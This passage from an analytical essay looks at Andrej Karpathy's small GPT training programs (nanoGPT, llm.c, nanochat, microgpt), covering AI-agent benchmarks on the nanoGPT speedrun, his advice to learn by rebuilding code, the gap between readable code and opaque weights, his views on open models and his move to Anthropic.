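The speedrun works partly because a newcomer can read the whole program, change one thing and see the effect within minutes. The chip company Cerebras also made use of nanoGPT's simplicity in gigaGPT, a 565-line version that trains models with more than 100 billion weights. Cerebras's machines have enough memory to run ordinary PyTorch code at that size, so the program needs no extra code for splitting a model across GPUs. This supports Karpathy's view that the model itself is simple, although Cerebras's hardware handles much of the difficulty.

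Optimizing for speed can also make the code harder to build on. One user replied to Karpathy's nanochat post that the further the design moves from a standard transformer, the more awkward it is to use for other experiments. The new value embeddings had disrupted this user's modifications. nanoGPT is deprecated and slower, but it doesn't have that problem.

### AI agents on the same task

Researchers have also used the speedrun to measure how well AI agents do research, since it involves a short training program with one number to improve. The 2025 paper *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned the record history into 19 tasks. In each, the agent gets the program that set one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. It may also get a hint, in one of three formats that range from pseudocode to something like a short paper. The agents struggled to reproduce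 the improvements even with hints.

By April 2026 the official history credited four records jointly to an AI system and a person. One of the systems, Station, discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. The history doesn't show how much the people guided these systems or how many attempts failed. Agents in Karpathy's own project, autoresearch, have also found ways to speed up nanochat.

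The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. In May 2026 it reported that two agents had done about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 GPU-hours, and had reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they produced few original ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

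Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs with 18 models, all without internet access. Each run had eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 training steps to reach the target loss. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its version eight times with random seeds it couldn't alter, and the average loss had to beat the target by at least a small margin.

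The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The best human claim at the time was 2,600, so the agent achieved 82% of the human reduction (564 of 690 steps). Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920. Most of the models tried similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe and removed changes that no longer helped.

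None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the task, which rewards small improvements. The ranking is also imprecise, because two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, while second and third place were 10 steps apart. In addition, the company continued only the most promising run of each model.

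Other set-ups give much lower figures. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. The share an agent recovers depends on the model, the time allowed and the period the researchers choose.

### Use and understanding

This activity shows that people can run Karpathy's code, alter it and build on it. It is much weaker evidence of how many of them understand it. Jordan and colleagues' repository had 2,272 stars and 241 forks in February 2025, but people can star or fork a project in a few clicks without reading the code. A new record is better evidence, because whoever set it must have understood at least the part they changed. Even so, several contestants gained seconds by upgrading PyTorch.

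Some people try to learn by rebuilding the programs. In *Llm.🔥*, a post on a programming forum, a developer describes translating llm.c into the language Mojo and writing new GPU routines for it. They started the project after feedback that their coding and mathematics weren't strong enough. They hoped to finish in two weeks but needed nearly four. A working translation of a hand-written backward pass is hard to produce without learning something about gradients. But this is one person's account, from someone who could already program and was willing to spend weeks on it. To find out what a typical reader gains, a researcher would have to test people before and after they worked through the code, and compare them with people who learned the same material from a textbook or a larger library.

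## What Karpathy says and does about openness and understanding

Each of three claims about Karpathy could be true without the others: that he believes people understand what they build, that he gives his code away, and that he thinks AI should be open. For example, a teacher who makes students build everything may still keep the course materials private, and a programmer who gives away teaching code may want the most powerful models to stay closed.

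### Learning by building

Karpathy advises people to rebuild his code, not just read it. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he quoted a line he attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman: "If I can't build it, I don't understand it." He argued that people who only read about a subject have gaps in their knowledge that they don't notice until they try to make a program work. He recommended that learners put nanochat on one monitor and write their own version on the other, looking at the original as often as they like but never copying and pasting. He also told listeners not to write blog posts or make slides, but this overstates his view, since he later recommended explaining things to other people as another way to find gaps.

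Karpathy admitted that a finished program is an awkward guide for this exercise. Programmers write code in chunks, and the final files don't show which chunk came first. To address this for microgpt, the 200-line program he published in February 2026, he also published six versions that lead up to it. The first only counts which letter follows which. The second is a small neural network with hand-derived gradients, and later versions add automatic gradients, attention, a full stack of blocks and finally the Adam optimiser.

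His rules for llm.c also favour readable code, most strictly in the main folder. He wrote in the README that he might reject a change that made the program 2% faster but added 500 lines of complex C. He allowed more complicated code in a side folder of hand-written GPU routines, ordered from simple to fast. He also kept early, simpler versions of the program for people who wanted to learn CUDA.

Karpathy accepted Nvidia's closed-source cuBLAS library under the same rule. He called this an easy decision because one readable line made the program much faster. He added that the library helps learners, who can measure their own routines against an expert's. So he uses the rule to keep the visible code readable, and he will hide a step when the gain is large enough.

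### "Everything else is just efficiency"

Karpathy writes that microgpt contains the full algorithm for training and running a GPT, and that "Everything else is just efficiency." The program uses only the libraries that come with Python. Its model has 4,192 weights: 432 in the table of input tokens, 256 for positions, 3,072 in a single block and 432 in the output layer.

microgpt replaces PyTorch's automatic gradients by storing every number with the numbers it came from and how strongly it depends on each. The backward pass starts at the loss, multiplies these dependencies along each path and adds the results where paths meet. For example, if L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, one path from a to L runs through the product and contributes b, or 3, while the other is direct and contributes 1. The gradient of L with respect to a is therefore 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004. PyTorch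 gives the same answer but works on large arrays of numbers at once.

Karpathy's sentence is mostly right about the algorithm. A larger GPT trains by the same loop of prediction, loss, backward pass and update. But several items on his list of what production systems add do more than save time. Companies filter and mix their training data, which changes what the model learns. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes every token in the successful ones more likely. Karpathy told Patel that this is a very noisy way to learn, because it also rewards the wrong steps in an answer that turned out well. The simplest form of reinforcement learning needs little new code, since the program can multiply each token's loss by the answer's score, but it teaches the model something that predicting existing text does not.

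"Just" also understates the differences in scale and data. microgpt trains in about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, on 1,000 names with roughly 7,000 tokens to predict. GPT-2 (124M) has about 30,000 times as many weights, and llm.c's 90-minute run used about 1.4 million times as many tokens. If training time grew in proportion to both, microgpt would need roughly 80,000 years to do the same training. A faster computer also wouldn't teach it facts that are missing from its list of names, such as geography.

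Karpathy has explored a version of this question by rebuilding a 1989 neural network by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that recognised handwritten digits. He halved its error using algorithmic ideas from the following 33 years, but to go further he needed ten times as much training data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms have contributed about equally to progress. This conclusion fits the sentence about efficiency only if that sentence describes how a GPT works, not why a large one is capable. His guide supports this reading, because he writes there that the additions are what make the algorithm work at scale.

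### Who writes the code

In a post quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, Karpathy called nanochat "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He said coding agents had been unhelpful on balance, and guessed that this was because the program was too unlike the code they were trained on.

As an example, he told Patel that he had written his own routine inside the optimiser to combine the gradients from several GPUs, but the agents kept trying to switch back to the ready-made PyTorch component that most programmers use. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions. He did let AI write some of the code that generates nanochat's report and some of the Rust code for its tokenizer. He already had a Python version of the tokenizer that he fully understood, as well as tests to compare the two.

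This is weaker evidence for a principle than it first appears. Karpathy wrote the code by hand because the agents did poor work, and he told Patel that rejecting AI tools completely was probably a mistake. He also didn't build nanochat to understand it. He said he already knew how to build such a system and hadn't necessarily learned anything from the work, most of which went into making the code clean enough for others to learn from.

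His habits changed within weeks. In a March 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December. He also said he had tried to get an agent to write microgpt, and it couldn't. If both statements are accurate, he worked out the design of microgpt but may not have typed all of it. He described his contribution as the "few bits" that agents can't come up with. He no longer planned to explain the program to people directly, because an agent that understood it could explain it to each person more patiently.

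In April Karpathy (2026) went further. His post about using an AI to build a personal wiki from his research material had spread widely, and he followed it with an "idea file", a deliberately vague description that readers could give to their own agents. He wrote that agents reduce the need to share "the specific code/app", because each person's agent can build a version that suits them.

This is reasonable for a personal tool, and the idea file is public and open to comments. But an idea file would be a poor way to publish nanoGPT, because people who want to learn from how its code is arranged need the code itself, and speedrun contestants need the same starting program to compare their results. The idea file also removes the step that Karpathy had recommended to Patel six months earlier, since someone whose agent builds the wiki gets a working wiki without finding out what they had failed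 to understand.

These statements are easier to reconcile if building by hand is a way to learn rather than a rule for all programming. Karpathy had trained GPT-style models many times before he let agents write his code. A beginner who starts with agents lacks that experience, and in the March interview Karpathy offers that person patient explanations in place of the practice he had called the only way to understand.

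### Readable code and unreadable weights

Karpathy himself gives the clearest statement of what readable code can't do. In his November 2023 talk, he described Llama 2's largest model as a file of weights and about 500 lines of C. According to an automatic transcript in Fafadalilian's *Andrej_Karpathy_voice*, a collection on Hugging Face, he said that everything in the code is "algorithmically understood and open", but "the magic really is in the parameters".

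Training the weights also accounts for nearly all the expense. Karpathy estimated that Meta needed about 6,000 GPUs for 12 days, at a cost of around $2 million, to compress roughly 10 terabytes of internet text into 140 gigabytes of weights. He compared the result to a zip file that can't restore the original. The model keeps the general character of the text and some of its facts, but no one can tell in advance which parts of its output are memorised and which are made up.

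Karpathy added that researchers know every mathematical operation in the network, but not how the billions of weights work together to produce a prediction. He gave the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't answer when asked who her son was. No line of code explains why the model could link the two names in only one direction. Karpathy called language models "mostly inscrutable artifacts" that people have to study by testing their behaviour, although he noted that interpretability researchers had worked out some of what happens inside.

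A program such as llama2.c therefore makes the procedure transparent but not the trained model. Anyone with the code and the weights can trace every multiplication behind an answer, but the trace is a list of billions of numbers with no indication of what any of them represents.

The difficulty appears even in microgpt. To explain attention, Karpathy gives a hypothetical example in which the model has reached the second "m" of the name "emma". He writes that it "might" have learned to look for recent vowels, and so pay attention to the "e". Finding out what it does at that point would require examining the 4,192 trained weights, because the 200 lines of code are the same whatever the model has learned. His claim in the same guide that the mechanism is "fully contained" in those lines is true only of the calculation.

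In April 2026, Karpathy made a related point about governments, writing that a 4,000-page spending bill is public but isn't transparent in practice because few people can process it. He expected AI to help more people do so. His short programs address the same problem in code. A reader can get through nanoGPT in an afternoon, while PyTorch is also public but too long for that. Open weights are a harder case because even experts can't simply read them, though anyone can download them.

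### How open he wants AI to be

Karpathy gives his own code away under permissive licences. He developed llm.c in public, with discussion on GitHub and Discord. He invited people to translate it into other programming languages and linked to their versions, which include Go, Java, Rust and Swift. He wanted nanochat to be "maximally forkable", meaning easy for others to copy and change. He kept control of the originals by requiring translations to live in separate repositories and deciding which changes to accept.

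His view of AI models in general is more moderate. He told No Priors that he is "a huge fan of open source" and compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs on most computers. He argued that industry wants a common platform that everyone feels safe using. He had made the same comparison in his 2023 talk, where he likened GPT and Claude to Windows and macOS. In March 2026 he estimated that open models were six to eight months behind the best closed ones, and he expected that pattern to continue, calling it "a pretty good setup overall".

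Karpathy wants an open alternative close behind the leading closed models so that power is less concentrated, but he doesn't argue that every model should be open. He said centralisation has a very poor record in politics and economics, and he wished there were more leading companies so that two or three people wouldn't make the important decisions behind closed doors. He also thought the industry had arrived at its present balance by accident.

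The comparison with Linux is weaker than it sounds, because anyone can rebuild Linux from its source code on an ordinary computer. Someone who downloads an open-weights model can run it and fine-tune it, but usually can't rebuild it, because the company has kept the training data and the training run cost millions. Karpathy acknowledged that the expense is the big difference. His own programs help with the code, which was already a small part of the problem compared with the data and computing power.

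### The move to Anthropic

On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced that he had joined Anthropic, which doesn't release the weights of its Claude models. According to *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (Axios, 2026), he joined the pretraining team, which handles the large training runs that give Claude its basic knowledge, and would help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects* (Roytburg, 2026) connects the job to Karpathy's autoresearch project.

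His stated reason was that the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative" and that he wanted to return to research and development. He added that he still cared deeply about education and planned to resume his work on it "in time".

Two months earlier he had set out both sides of such a decision on No Priors. He said that employees of a leading lab have a large financial interest in its success, feel pressure about what to say, and may have little influence when the stakes are high. He felt "a bit more aligned with humanity" outside. But the labs are opaque, and he worried that outsiders' judgment would drift because they couldn't see what was coming. He preferred to go back and forth, and said he might like to join a lab for a while.

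The move fits that plan, and it doesn't contradict his view of open models, since he had already accepted that the best models would be closed. It is harder to reconcile with what he told Patel in October 2025, which was that he could help at a lab but might not make a unique difference there, and that he could add more through education. If lab employees feel pressure about what they say, as he has suggested, then anything he says about openness while at Anthropic is weaker evidence of his views than what he said before.

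His employment alone doesn't show which reasons mattered most to him. He may have wanted access to the frontier, the research, the money, or several of these. His second period at OpenAI, which also kept its best models closed, is just as ambiguous.

### Principle or craft

The best argument that Karpathy's commitment is principled starts from a fear he described to Patel. He thought advanced AI would most likely leave fewer and fewer people understanding the systems around them, and then lead to a loss of control. He wanted education to keep people from being sidelined, and he called nanochat a "ramp to knowledge". If the programs are a small part of an effort to keep AI understandable, that would explain why he gave up speed and features for readability, and why he kept publishing for six years through several changes of job. He showed a similar preference outside machine learning when,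 in his posts about the AI-built wiki, he praised keeping personal data in ordinary files that the owner can inspect, control and use with any company's AI.

But Karpathy's interest in teaching and craft explains the same programs with fewer assumptions. He calls microgpt an "art project" and the product of a "decade-long obsession". He thinks it is beautiful, and is pleased that the code fits exactly into three columns. He told Patel that he loves untangling a subject until each step depends only on the one before. In the *llm.c* README he gives education and speed as his goals and doesn't mention who should control AI. nanochat was also the final project for a course that his company, Eureka Labs, was developing. And he told No Priors that training GPT-2 models was a "playground" for something that interested him more, language models that improve language models, which the leading labs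 are also pursuing in private.

The programs don't show how far Karpathy would go for openness, because publishing them revealed so little. The designs of GPT-2 and Llama 2 were already public, and no company lost an advantage when he rewrote them clearly. A better test would be whether he published a valuable method that was still secret and his to release. The programs do suggest that he is committed to making known methods understandable, and he has kept spending time on it. The evidence that he wants AI models to be open comes mainly from his interviews, where he asks for a strong open alternative but accepts that the most advanced models are closed.
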